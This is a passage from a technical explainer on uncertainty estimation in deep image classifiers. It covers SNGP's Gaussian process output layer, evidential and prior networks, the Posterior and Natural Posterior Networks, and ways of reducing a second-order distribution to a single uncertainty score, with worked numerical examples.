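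A trained network may preserve distances much better than these worst cases, but the guarantee is informative only when α is small. A small α keeps every block close to copying its input, which limits what the network can learn.

### What breaks the bounds

The proof requires the input and the features to have the same number of dimensions, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 values and the Wide ResNet outputs 640 features. Any continuous function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one maps some different points to the same place. In the blocks that shrink the image, the shortcut around g is a learned layer, so it no longer passes x through unchanged, as the derivation assumes. The 2020 experiments then used a random matrix to reduce the features to 128 dimensions before the Gaussian process. Liu and colleagues accept that strict preservation is impossible, and probably undesirable,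 since a classifier has to discard irrelevant detail. Photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so a network could still keep most of them apart.

Batch normalisation, which divides each channel by its standard deviation over a batch of images, can undo the limit on the weights. If a channel's standard deviation is 0.1, distances in that channel are multiplied by ten, and a limit of 0.9 becomes 9.

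Liu and colleagues also set the limit c well above 1. They used c = 6 for the Wide ResNet because smaller values on convolutional layers reduced accuracy. Each correction g in that network contains two convolutional layers, so the bound on its Lipschitz constant is 36 even before batch normalisation. The lower bound 1 − α is then negative, and any distance satisfies a negative lower bound. Liu and colleagues note that α < 1 is a sufficient condition, so violating it does not prove that features collapse. They suspect that their procedure controls the norm of a convolution imprecisely, and they ask whether some other mechanism preserves the distances. They recommend searching for the smallest c that keeps the original accuracy.

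In the networks people train in practice, spectral normalisation only mildly constrains the weights and has no proven effect on feature collapse, so its value has to be measured. In the 2022 tests on CIFAR-10, the Gaussian process head detected unfamiliar images about as well without spectral normalisation.

Even a perfect guarantee would apply to distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of how much two images differ in meaning. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change most of its values without changing its content. Liu and colleagues reply that a bound on pixel distance implies a looser bound on meaningful distance, as long as the ratio between the two stays finite. The looser bound prevents extreme distortion but does not identify which changes matter. Liu and colleagues suggest combining SNGP with data augmentation, which teaches a network which changes to ignore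 by training it on altered copies of its images.

### The Gaussian process output layer

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before training, each logit has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 at every point, and the correlation between the logits of two images depends on how close their features are:

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

Training images reduce the variance around their own features. With a single noise-free training point, the variance at distance r is 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0.22 at r = 0.5, 0.63 at r = 1 and 0.98 at r = 2. Beyond r = 2 it barely changes, so two distant inputs get almost the same variance even if one is much farther away than the other. The mean returns to zero over similar distances, which also moves the prediction towards uniform.

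Computing this exactly requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per training image, or 1.3 million of each for ImageNet. SNGP approximates it with D random features, usually 1,024:

φ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(W h(x) + b)

The entries of W are drawn from a standard normal distribution and those of b uniformly between 0 and 2π, and both stay fixed during training. The approximation uses the identity 2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B). In the product of two images' random features, the A + B term averages to zero over the random offsets b, and the A − B term averages to exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). The product φ(x)·φ(x′) therefore estimates k. With 1,024 features, its typical error for two distant images is about 0.03, so the estimated similarity does not converge to zero as images get further apart. In a one-dimensional example, Liu and colleagues observed small periodic ripples that an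 exact Gaussian process does not have.

Each class k has a learned weight vector βₖ, and its mean logit is

fₖ(x) = φ(x)ᵀβₖ

This is a linear classifier on 1,024 cosine features, so the Laplace approximation applies to it easily. It centres a Gaussian on the trained βₖ, with a covariance Cₖ whose inverse is a sum over the training images:

Cₖ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents the prior, and pᵢₖ is the probability that the trained network gives to class k for image i. The variance of the logit for a new image is

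σₖ²(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Cₖ φ(x)

Each training image reduces the variance for images with similar features. The reduction depends on the image's weight, p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and almost zero for a confident prediction. Suppose 5,000 training images share the same features. If the network gives each a probability of 0.9, their weights sum to 450, and the variance at those features is 1/451, or about 0.002. If it gives each a probability of 0.999, the weights sum to 5 and the variance is about 0.17. When a network fits its training set almost perfectly, the variance can therefore be substantial even on the training images, which limits how much higher it can be for other images.

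With 1,000 classes, separate covariances would contain about a billion numbers. The 2022 version therefore uses one shared covariance for tasks with many classes, and replaces pᵢₖ in the sum with the largest class probability for image i. The top class always has the largest p(1 − p), and larger weights mean a smaller variance. The shared covariance is therefore a lower bound on the separate covariances, although Liu and colleagues describe it as an upper bound.

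### The algorithm in order

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw W and b at random and keep them fixed.
2. For each batch of images, take a gradient step on the backbone and on the vectors βₖ, using cross-entropy plus a penalty of ½‖β‖².
3. Apply spectral normalisation to the backbone's weights.
4. During the last pass through the data, add each batch's terms to the inverse covariance.
5. Invert the result once.

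For a new image, the network computes h(x), then φ(x), and then the mean logits and the variance. With D = 1,024, computing the variance takes about a million multiplications per covariance matrix, a tiny fraction of the computation in the backbone.

In practice, the inventors departed from the theory in three ways. The penalty in step 2 comes from the prior on β, but they set it to zero in the 2020 experiments. The covariance formula assumes fixed features, but they kept training the backbone during the last pass and found that this made no significant difference. For ImageNet, they replaced the exact sum in step 4 with a moving average over batches. This average scales with the batch size instead of the training set size, so the scale of the resulting variance is partly arbitrary.

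The version that Mucsányi and colleagues benchmarked differs in further respects.

| Step | Inventors' versions | Mucsányi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random matrix W | Independent normal entries | Semi-orthogonal (perpendicular rows or columns) |
| Weight of each training image in the inverse covariance | p(1 − p) | 1 |
| Training loss | Cross-entropy on the mean logits | Cross-entropy on the mean prediction over sampled logits |
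| Reading the output | 10 samples (2020) or a formula (2022) | 1,000 samples |
| Spectral normalisation of batch-normalisation layers | Not specified | Optional, chosen by tuning |

Some of these changes probably matter little. Mucsányi and colleagues noticed no difference between 10 and 10,000 samples, and Liu and colleagues gained nothing meaningful from orthogonal random features. The change to the weights matters more. A weight of 1 is correct for regression with squared error, and it makes the variance depend only on where the training features lie. In the example of 5,000 images with identical features, the variance would be 0.0002 however confident the network was. The benchmark's variance is therefore a purer measure of distance than the original version's, and results for one may not apply to the other.

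### From logits to probabilities

The output layer gives each image a Gaussian over its logits. Repeatedly sampling logits from this Gaussian and applying the softmax to each sample produces a second-order distribution. For example, suppose the mean logits are (4, 1, 0) and each logit has a variance of 10 (a standard deviation of 3.16). Random draws of −1, 0.5 and 0.2 standard deviations from the means give logits of about (0.84, 2.58, 0.63) and probabilities of (0.13, 0.76, 0.11). This sample favours the second class, although the mean logits clearly favour the first.

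The alternative is the mean-field formula, which needs no samples:

p(y|x) = softmax( f(x) / √(1 + (π/8) σ²(x)) )

The constant π/8 comes from the two-class case, where a rescaled normal distribution function closely matches the sigmoid curve and has a simple average under Gaussian noise. For logits of (4, 1, 0), the formula gives these probabilities:

| Variance σ² | Logits divided by | Probabilities |
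|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.70, 0.18, 0.12 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.46, 0.29, 0.25 |

The confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.70 as the variance rises from 0 to 10, but the predicted class stays the same because the formula divides all the logits by the same positive number. The class is only guaranteed to stay the same if the logits share a variance. If the first logit had a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0, dividing each by its own number would turn 4 and 1 into 0.63 and 1, and the prediction would change.

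The formula amounts to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image. Its effect depends heavily on the kernel amplitude, a constant that multiplies k and sets the highest variance the layer can output. With an amplitude of 1, the variance cannot rise much above 1, so the formula would divide the logits by only about 1.18 even for an image very far from the training data. Liu and colleagues choose the amplitude by minimising the cross-entropy on held-out images from the training distribution. They found that it strongly affects calibration but has little effect on OOD detection. They suggest that OOD detection changes little because multiplying every variance by a constant leaves the ranking of images unchanged.

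They also report that the formula and sampling perform similarly, and they used the formula for their 2022 results. But the formula returns only a single probability vector, so a user who wants to measure disagreement between plausible predictions has to draw samples or use σ² directly.

### What the variance leaves out

SNGP models uncertainty only in its output layer. The backbone has one fixed set of weights, so the variance does not reflect the features that another training run might have learned. Liu and colleagues call the method "last-layer-oriented" and recommend training an ensemble of SNGP networks where resources allow. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (Fortuin, Collier and colleagues, 2021) also says that SNGP only partly captures model uncertainty.

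Their own extension, HetSNGP, deals with a different omission. ImageNet contains about a hundred breeds of dog, and people often confuse similar ones. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and the Gaussian process variance does not measure it. HetSNGP therefore adds noise of the kind used in HET to the logits of SNGP:

u(x) = f(x) + d(x) ⊙ ε + V(x) ε′

Here f(x) is a sample of the logits from the Gaussian process, ε and ε′ are vectors of standard normal noise, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The network predicts d(x) and V(x) from the image's features. The vector d(x) scales the independent noise for each class. The matrix V(x) produces noise that classes share, which can raise the logit of one breed while lowering that of a similar breed. A full covariance matrix between classes would need 477 million entries per image for the largest dataset tested, which has 21,843 classes. V(x) has only a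 few columns, and a variant with fewer parameters learns one matrix for all images and rescales its rows for each image.

During training, HetSNGP samples only the label noise and uses the current values of the weights β. At test time, it samples both the noise and the weights, divides the logits by a tuned temperature, applies the softmax and averages the resulting probabilities. The two variances add up, so the Gaussian process contributes a large variance far from the training data, whatever the noise layer predicts. Its contribution is small close to the data, where the label noise dominates.

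Stacking the label noise on top of the Gaussian process was the only arrangement Fortuin and colleagues found that reliably separated the two. They also tried putting the label noise directly into the likelihood of the Gaussian process, and adding two separate random variables side by side. In both designs the two parts competed to explain the uncertainty, and the noise layer tended to account for as much of it as possible. They observed the separation in training, but nothing in the model forces the noise layer to represent label noise alone. HetSNGP also keeps SNGP's single fixed backbone, so they propose an ensemble version, which covers uncertainty about the backbone but requires running several networks.

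## How a posterior network works

A posterior network (PostNet) computes its second-order distribution in closed form as a Dirichlet distribution, so it needs neither extra heads nor random samples. The Dirichlet parameters grow with the density of training images around the new image in feature space. "Posterior" refers to this distribution over class probabilities, not to a distribution over weights. PostNet has a single fixed set of weights, so, like SNGP, it leaves out uncertainty about the backbone.

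### Updating a Dirichlet distribution by counting

If a Dirichlet distribution over K classes has parameters β₁ to β_K, its density at a probability vector π is proportional to

π₁^(β₁ − 1) · π₂^(β₂ − 1) · … · π_K^(β_K − 1)

If β₀ is the sum of the parameters, the probability of class k has

mean = βₖ / β₀ and variance = βₖ(β₀ − βₖ) / (β₀²(β₀ + 1))

With parameters (1, 1, 1), every probability vector is equally plausible. The parameters (100, 100, 100) give the same mean, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but the standard deviation of each probability falls from 0.24 to 0.03. Parameters below 1 push the density towards the corners, where one class has nearly all the probability.

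The distribution is convenient because observations update it by simple addition. Suppose somebody samples animals from a population with unknown proportions of cats, dogs and foxes. The probability of the observed labels is a product of powers of π, with each class's count as its exponent. Multiplying this by a Dirichlet density with parameters αₖ adds the exponents, so the result is another Dirichlet with

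βₖ = αₖ + Nₖ

where Nₖ is the number of observations of class k. Starting from (1, 1, 1), eight cats, one dog and one fox give (9, 2, 2), with a mean of 0.69 for cats and a standard deviation of 0.12. After 800 cats, 100 dogs and 100 foxes, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.01.

An image classifier cannot count in this way, because each photograph usually appears once in the training set, with one label. It needs pseudo-counts, which are estimates of how many observations of each class a new image is worth. Malinin and Gales (2018) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* that ordinary training doesn't provide them. If the Dirichlet parameters are the exponentials of the logits, the mean of the distribution equals the softmax output. Adding 3 to every logit multiplies every parameter by about 20 and makes the distribution much narrower, but it changes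 neither the mean nor the cross-entropy loss.

### Evidential deep learning

One solution is to have the network output the pseudo-counts directly and to change the loss. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) replaced the softmax with a function such as ReLU and called its outputs evidence. Each Dirichlet parameter is the evidence for a class plus one. Their uncertainty score is K/β₀, where K is the number of classes and β₀ is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. The score is 1 when there is no evidence for any class. If there are ten classes and the network outputs 40 units of evidence for one and none for the others, then β₀ is 50, the mean probability of the top class is 41/50 = 0.82, and the uncertainty is 10/50 = 0.2.

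The main part of the loss is the expected squared distance between π and the correct label, which for a Dirichlet equals

Σₖ [(yₖ − mₖ)² + mₖ(1 − mₖ)/(β₀ + 1)]

Here mₖ is the mean probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the ten-class example, this loss is 0.04 if the top class is correct and 1.64 if it is wrong. With no evidence, the loss is 0.98. The network therefore does best by producing evidence only for images it can classify correctly.

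A regulariser strengthens this effect. It removes the evidence for the correct class, then penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the resulting distribution to the flat Dirichlet. The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. The penalty's weight grows over the first ten passes through the data, because a strong penalty at the start could leave the network stuck making uniform predictions for images it has not yet learned to classify.

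Sensoy and colleagues also tried the expected cross-entropy as the main loss but rejected it because it produced excessively large pseudo-counts and less stable results. Even the squared-error loss acts only on the training images, so the network can output any amount of evidence for an image of a house number or a patch of noise.

### Prior networks

Malinin and Gales dealt with unfamiliar images by including some in training. Their prior network also outputs Dirichlet parameters, but they trained it to match a target distribution for each image. The target for a familiar image is narrow and close to the corner for the correct class. With ten classes, a chosen total of 100 and a mean of 0.01 for each wrong class, the target parameters are 91 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others. The target for an OOD image is the flat Dirichlet, with every parameter equal to 1. The loss is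 the sum of the KL divergences from the two kinds of target to the network's output.

This loss handles ambiguous images poorly. Suppose people label one kind of image "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half. The two targets are in different corners, so a single Dirichlet must be wide to cover both, but a wide distribution is supposed to signal an unfamiliar image. According to the survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021), Malinin and Gales later reversed the direction of the divergence. With that change, the best compromise has the average of the two sets of parameters, which is 46 for cat, 46 for dog and 1 for every other class. That distribution is narrow and centred midway between the two classes, as it should be for an ambiguous image.

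The need for OOD images is harder to remove. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, object that a developer seldom has them, and that no finite set can represent everything outside the training distribution. They trained a prior network on handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the OOD examples. It scored 100 out of 100 at detecting clothing but only 78 at detecting handwritten Japanese characters. They also note that nothing bounds the total evidence a prior network can assign across all possible inputs. They designed PostNet to impose such a bound using only the training data.

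### PostNet step by step

For a new image x, PostNet makes its prediction as follows:

1. An encoder, which is the backbone plus a small output layer, maps the image to a short vector z. The default length is six numbers.
2. For each class k, a density model computes p(z|k), the density of that class's training images at z.
3. The density times the number of training images in the class, Nₖ, is the pseudo-count. Adding one gives the Dirichlet parameter: βₖ = 1 + Nₖ · p(z|k).
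4. The mean prediction for each class is βₖ/β₀.

The density model is a normalising flow, an invertible function g that maps z to a space where the data follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The density at z is the Gaussian density at g(z), multiplied by the factor by which g expands volume around z. In one dimension, g(z) = 2z describes data packed twice as tightly as a standard Gaussian, and the factor of 2 keeps the total probability at 1. PostNet usually chains six radial flows, which each stretch or contract space around a learned centre. Together they have about 80 parameters per class, compared with 138 million in the largest encoder Charpentier and colleagues used.

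Suppose there are ten classes with 5,000 training images each, as in CIFAR-10. The network might map a clear photograph of a cat to a point where the density is 0.02 for cats and 0.0001 for every other class. The pseudo-counts are then 100 for cats and 0.5 for each other class, so β is 101 for cats and 1.5 for each other class. The total β₀ is 114.5, the mean prediction for cats is 0.88, and the uncertainty K/β₀ is 0.087. If all ten pseudo-counts are close to zero, every β is close to 1, the mean prediction is nearly uniform and the uncertainty is close to 1.

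The same calculation can be written as a weighted average of two predictions. Without the 1 added to each class, the pseudo-counts give cats a probability of 100/104.5 = 0.96. PostNet's mean gives this prediction a weight of 0.913 and the uniform prediction a weight of 0.087, which equals the uncertainty K/β₀. Liu and colleagues derived a weighted average of the same form in their argument for SNGP. PostNet sets the weights by density, so it doesn't need a separate model of what lies outside the training data.

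### The training loss

PostNet trains the encoder and the flows together. For an image with correct class y, the loss is the expected cross-entropy minus λ times the entropy of the Dirichlet:

L = ψ(β₀) − ψ(β_y) − λ · H(β)

H(β) = log B(β) + (β₀ − K) ψ(β₀) − Σₖ (βₖ − 1) ψ(βₖ)

B(β) = Γ(β₁) · … · Γ(β_K) / Γ(β₀)

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to non-integers. The digamma function ψ is the derivative of log Γ, and ψ(x) is close to log x for large x. Both have fast numerical routines, so training needs no sampling.

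The expected cross-entropy penalises spread as well as errors. For the photograph of the cat, it is 0.126, compared with 0.125 for the ordinary cross-entropy of the mean prediction. For the flat Dirichlet, the two values are 2.83 and 2.30. Training can therefore lower this term by raising the evidence, even where the mean stays the same.

The entropy term instead favours a wide distribution. For a single labelled image, the loss is lowest when β is 1 + 1/λ for the correct class and 1 for the others. The Bayesian derivation of the loss gives λ = 1, so the correct class gets β = 2, which is the ordinary update for one observation. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁵, which raises that optimum to 100,001, and report that the results are fairly insensitive to λ. An entropy term this weak puts almost no limit on the evidence. A wider objection to these methods is that their losses do not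 determine the spread of the distribution at all.

### A fixed budget of evidence

The limit has to come from the flows. A probability density integrates to 1, so the pseudo-counts for class k, integrated over the whole latent space (the space of vectors z), always add up to Nₖ:

∫ Nₖ · p(z|k) dz = Nₖ

Charpentier and colleagues call this a certainty budget. Raising the density around the training images lowers it elsewhere, so PostNet can learn to be uncertain away from those images without seeing any OOD images. In the example, the region where the density for cats is at least 0.02 can have a volume of at most 1/0.02 = 50, however long training lasts. Evidential deep learning has no such constraint.

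Charpentier and colleagues tested how much the flows matter by removing them from a PostNet trained on measurements of motor currents. Its score for detecting two left-out classes fell from 89 to 31. Keeping the flows but replacing the loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered the score only to 83. On a second dataset, of image-region measurements, removing the flows lowered the score from 98 to 35.

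But the budget is spread over the latent space, and a very unusual image can still land in a dense region. Feature collapse, for example, could give a house number the same 100 pseudo-counts as a cat. Ulmer and colleagues describe evidence that networks may recognise an unfamiliar object by the absence of known features rather than the presence of new ones. An image with the known features of a cat and some strange ones could therefore get as much evidence as an ordinary cat image.

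A density also depends on the units of z. If the encoder halves all six coordinates, every volume shrinks by a factor of 64 and every density grows by the same factor. The 100 pseudo-counts become 6,400, even though the training data and the relative positions of the images haven't changed. The loss falls as the evidence for the correct class rises, so training encourages this shrinking. Charpentier and colleagues apply batch normalisation to the encoder's output, mainly to keep training stable, but it also holds the overall scale roughly steady. Images of the same class can still crowd together. A pseudo-count of 100 is therefore not comparable to 100 real observations, and its absolute size means little unless it is checked against actual errors.

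### Practical difficulties

The number of dimensions in z strongly affects the pseudo-counts. The table shows the pseudo-count at the centre of a class of 5,000 images whose vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation in every direction.

| Length of z | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 796 | 3,183 | 12,732 |
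| 6 | 20 | 1,290 | 82,600 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 523 | 535,000 |
| 32 | 0.0000000008 | 3.6 | 16 billion |

In 32 dimensions, a modest change in how tightly the images cluster takes the evidence from almost zero to billions. Small errors in the fitted density have similarly large effects. Charpentier and colleagues tried 2, 6, 10 and 32 dimensions on two datasets of measurements, and performance dropped at 32. They found that having no more dimensions than classes was generally enough.

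Pseudo-counts near zero also stall training. A small relative change in the density changes βₖ in proportion to the pseudo-count, so at a pseudo-count of 0.0000000008 the loss gives the encoder and the flow almost no gradient. This can happen when the flow's high-density region misses the encoder's outputs for the images. When Charpentier and colleagues fixed a pretrained encoder and trained only the flows, accuracy on the motor data was 15% without batch normalisation and 98% with it. Joint training still gave better uncertainty estimates than training the flows alone.

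The number of classes matters because each one contributes a prior count of 1. Suppose ImageNet's 1,000 classes had the densities of the earlier example, 0.02 for the top class and 0.0001 for the others, with 1,300 training images each. The top class would have a β of 27, but the total would be 1,156, so the class's mean probability would be only 0.02. Raising it to 0.88 would take about 8,300 pseudo-counts, roughly six times the number of training images in the class. This is possible because a density can exceed 1, but only if the encoder places the images of each class very close together. The network also has to evaluate 1,000 flows for every image.

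An imbalanced training set lowers the evidence for rare classes. If the cat class had only 500 images, the same density of 0.02 would give a β of 11 instead of 101. The mean for cats would fall to 0.45 and the uncertainty would rise to 0.41. More uncertainty is reasonable for a class with few examples, but if one threshold on β₀ is used for all classes, clear images of rare classes are harder to tell from OOD images.

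PostNet's class predictions come from the same densities as its uncertainty, so a poorly fitted flow can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, PostNet classified 84.9% of test images correctly, compared with 82.8% for Monte Carlo dropout with the same VGG16 backbone. On ImageNet, however, Mucsányi and colleagues found it less accurate than most methods, which cancelled its advantage in the refusal task.

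### The Natural Posterior Network

The Natural Posterior Network (NatPN) separates the class prediction from the amount of evidence. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, replaced the K flows with a single flow fitted to the vectors of all the training images. An ordinary linear head with a softmax turns z into class probabilities χₖ, and the flow's density determines the total evidence n:

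βₖ = 1 + n · χₖ, with n = N_H · p(z)

For example, if there are ten classes, n is 100 and χ gives cats a probability of 0.9, then β is 91 for cats and about 2.1 for each of the others. The mean for cats is 91/110 = 0.83. An error in the flow now changes how far the prediction moves towards uniform, but it cannot change which class comes first. One flow takes much less compute than 1,000. Rare classes no longer get less evidence just because their own counts are small, although they still contribute less to the shared density.

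The budget N_H can be the number of training images, but NatPN's inventors found it better to let it grow with H, the length of z. Ulmer and colleagues give their formula:

log N_H = ½ [H log(2π) + log(H + 1)]

The first term cancels the fall in density that makes the evidence vanish in the table's first column. The evidence at the centre of a standard Gaussian is then always √(H + 1), which is 2.6 for six dimensions and 5.7 for 32. These values are too small for a confident prediction. With ten classes and n = 2.6, no class can have a mean probability above 0.29, so the encoder still has to pack the training images more tightly than a standard Gaussian. With this budget, the evidence also no longer reflects the number of training images.

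NatPN uses the same kind of loss as PostNet, with λ chosen by search. Charpentier and colleagues also train the flow alone, with the encoder fixed, before and after joint training, so that the flow assigns high density to the training vectors. Training the flow beforehand reduces the risk that joint training starts with near-zero evidence everywhere.

Several NatPNs can also be combined by adding up their evidence. A network that assigns little evidence to an image then contributes almost nothing, whereas an ordinary ensemble gives every member the same weight. If the members share a training set, though, adding up their evidence counts the same images several times, and the combined distribution becomes narrower without any new data.

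NatPN comes with a guarantee for inputs far from the data. If a ReLU encoder receives an input x multiplied by a growing number δ, the evidence tends to zero for almost every x, and the prediction returns to uniform. As in the proof by Hein and colleagues, δx eventually stays inside one region, where the encoder is a linear map plus a constant:

z = δVx + a

If the rows of the matrix V are linearly independent, Vx is nonzero for almost all inputs, so z goes to infinity. A density that integrates to 1 and has bounded derivatives must fall to zero there. The softmax head may still become certain of one class, but its output cannot exceed 1, so its product with n goes to zero as n does, and every β tends to 1.

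Like the theorem of Hein and colleagues, the guarantee does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. It also holds only in the limit, so any particular unfamiliar image could still receive high evidence. The NatPN paper acknowledges that the method detects unfamiliar images only with respect to its task. It gives the example of a network that classifies shapes, which would probably miss a change of colour because its latent space need not represent colour.

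### Later work on training

Most of the practical difficulties involve the match between encoder and flow. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) studied this in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, testing NatPN and a Gaussian process method called DUE. Giving the encoder and the uncertainty head different learning rates improved NatPN's probabilities and its OOD detection on CIFAR-100. Training both parts together worked better on most measures than training only the head. Batch normalisation or restarting the encoder's last layer could also improve NatPN substantially.

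They also varied the data used to pre-train the encoder. The table shows NatPN's results on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50. OOD detection is based on the evidence, and its results are averaged over five datasets.

| Earlier training of the encoder | Accuracy | OOD detection (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 85.8 |
| 10% of CIFAR-100 | 67.3% | 78.5 |
| All of CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 76.9 |
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 89.1 |

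Charpentier and colleagues conclude that plenty of high-quality data makes it easier for the uncertainty head to estimate uncertainty. The ImageNet row supports this, but both encoders pretrained on CIFAR-100 did worse than one without pretraining. The benefit seems to come from the additional images rather than from training in two stages.

Changing the prior count or the weight of the entropy term had little effect, except that a very strong entropy term reduced performance, especially on data with little label noise. A longer z improved accuracy, but making z too long caused numerical instability and worsened OOD detection, much as it had with PostNet.

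The study also tested whether a constraint like SNGP's would keep the encoder from discarding information. The constraint reduced feature collapse, mostly through the residual connections, and sometimes improved OOD detection on simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and a set of tissue images it brought no significant improvement, and it could lower accuracy on shifted data. For example, when the researchers trained on grey digits and tested on coloured ones, an encoder forced to preserve colour was less accurate, because colour was irrelevant to identifying the digit.

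## Turning a distribution into one uncertainty score

Second-order distributions have no natural order, so a threshold cannot separate them directly. One may have a mean closer to uniform while another is more spread out. An estimator orders them by reducing each distribution to a single number. Mucsányi and colleagues always predict the top class of the mean prediction, so the choice of estimator does not affect their classifications or accuracy.

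### The estimators

Most estimators work on M probability vectors, π⁽¹⁾ to π⁽ᴹ⁾, which are either the outputs of M heads or M random samples. The mean prediction π̄ is their ordinary average. The central prediction averages their logarithms instead:

π̃ = softmax( (1/M) Σₘ log π⁽ᵐ⁾ )

The central prediction gives confident heads more influence than the mean prediction does. If one head outputs (0.99, 0.01) and another outputs (0.5, 0.5), the first class has a probability of 0.745 in the mean prediction and 0.909 in the central prediction.

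The entropy of a probability vector π is H(π) = −Σₖ πₖ log πₖ. It is 0 if one class has all the probability and log C if all C classes are equally likely. The KL divergence between two probability vectors p and q is KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ). The table lists the main estimators with their usual interpretations, where "total" means aleatoric plus epistemic uncertainty. Varₘ is the variance over the M predictions, and fₖ is the logit of class k.

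| Estimator | Formula | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the mean prediction | H(π̄) | Total |
| Entropy of the central prediction | H(π̃) | Total |
| Average entropy | (1/M) Σₘ H(π⁽ᵐ⁾) | Aleatoric |
| One minus the maximum probability of the mean | 1 − maxₖ π̄ₖ | Total |
| One minus the maximum probability of the central prediction | 1 − maxₖ π̃ₖ | Total |
| One minus the average maximum probability | 1 − (1/M) Σₘ maxₖ πₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ | Aleatoric |
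| Mutual information | H(π̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(π⁽ᵐ⁾) | Epistemic |
| Expected divergence from the central prediction | (1/M) Σₘ KL(π̃‖π⁽ᵐ⁾) | Epistemic |
| Variance of the probabilities | (1/C) Σₖ Varₘ(πₖ⁽ᵐ⁾) | Epistemic |
| Variance of the logits | (1/C) Σₖ Varₘ(fₖ⁽ᵐ⁾) | Epistemic |
| Dempster–Shafer score | C / (C + Σₖ exp(fₖ)) | Lack of evidence |

Entropy and maximum probability rank single predictions identically when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three or more. For example, the prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an entropy of 0.69 and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has an entropy of 0.95, so entropy ranks the second as more uncertain. One minus the maximum probability is 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so it ranks the first as more uncertain. This score also lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the chance of an error, so it suits measurements of calibration.

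The Dempster–Shafer score extends the uncertainty K/β₀ from evidential deep learning to other networks by treating exp(fₖ) as the pseudo-count of class k. Unlike the other scores for a single prediction, it depends on the overall level of the logits. If all ten logits are 0, the score is 10/20 = 0.5, and adding 3 to each lowers it to 0.05. Cross-entropy training does not directly control this level, as Malinin and Gales pointed out, so the score may reflect arbitrary effects of training as well as evidence. The variance of the logits has a similar weakness, because it is nonzero for two heads whose logits differ only by a constant, even though their predictions are identical.

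### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of the mean prediction is the sum of the average entropy and the mutual information. To derive this, replace the first π̄ₖ in the entropy formula with the average over the M predictions:

H(π̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ πₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ log π̄ₖ

Then write log π̄ₖ as log πₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ − log(πₖ⁽ᵐ⁾/π̄ₖ):

H(π̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(π⁽ᵐ⁾) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(π⁽ᵐ⁾‖π̄)

The last term is the mutual information, which is therefore the average divergence of the individual predictions from their mean. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the predictions are the same.

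Suppose we pick one of the M heads at random and draw a label from its probabilities. Mutual information, a term from information theory, measures how much the label reveals, on average, about which head produced it. At most, the label identifies the head exactly, so the score cannot exceed log M. For five heads that limit is 1.61, whereas the entropy of the mean over ImageNet's 1,000 classes can reach 6.91.

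Three images and an ensemble with two heads show how the terms differ.

| Image | Head 1 | Head 2 | Entropy of the mean | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Disputed | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Clear | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

A radiologist with time for only one of these images would choose the ambiguous one when ranking by average entropy and the disputed one when ranking by mutual information. The entropy of the mean gives those two images the same score. The clear image gets the same score as the disputed one under average entropy, and the same score as the ambiguous one under mutual information.

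The right order depends on the purpose. According to the mean prediction, the classifier has an even chance of being wrong on each image, the ambiguous one and the disputed one, so a hospital that wants to avoid errors should refer both. A developer choosing images for experts to label would prefer the disputed one, because another label for the ambiguous image would probably improve the network little.

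### The Bregman decomposition

The entropy split uses only the model's own predictions, so it cannot register an error that all the heads share. The Bregman decomposition includes the true label probabilities, π*, which experimenters approximate with the labels of several annotators. For cross-entropy loss it is

average loss = H(π*) + KL(π*‖π̃) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(π̃‖π⁽ᵐ⁾)

The left side is the expected loss of a head picked at random. On the right, H(π*) is the aleatoric term, the middle term is the bias, and the last is the epistemic term. The same construction works for any Bregman divergence, which is a measure of difference derived from a convex function. KL divergence and squared distance are both examples.

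Suppose the true probabilities for the disputed image are (0.8, 0.2). The central prediction is (0.5, 0.5), and the average loss of 1.204 splits into 0.500 for aleatoric uncertainty, 0.193 for bias and 0.511 for disagreement. Now suppose annotators split evenly over the image on which both heads output (0.9, 0.1). The average loss is again 1.204, but the aleatoric term is 0.693, the bias is 0.511 and the disagreement is zero, so every disagreement score would be zero for this image, indicating complete certainty.

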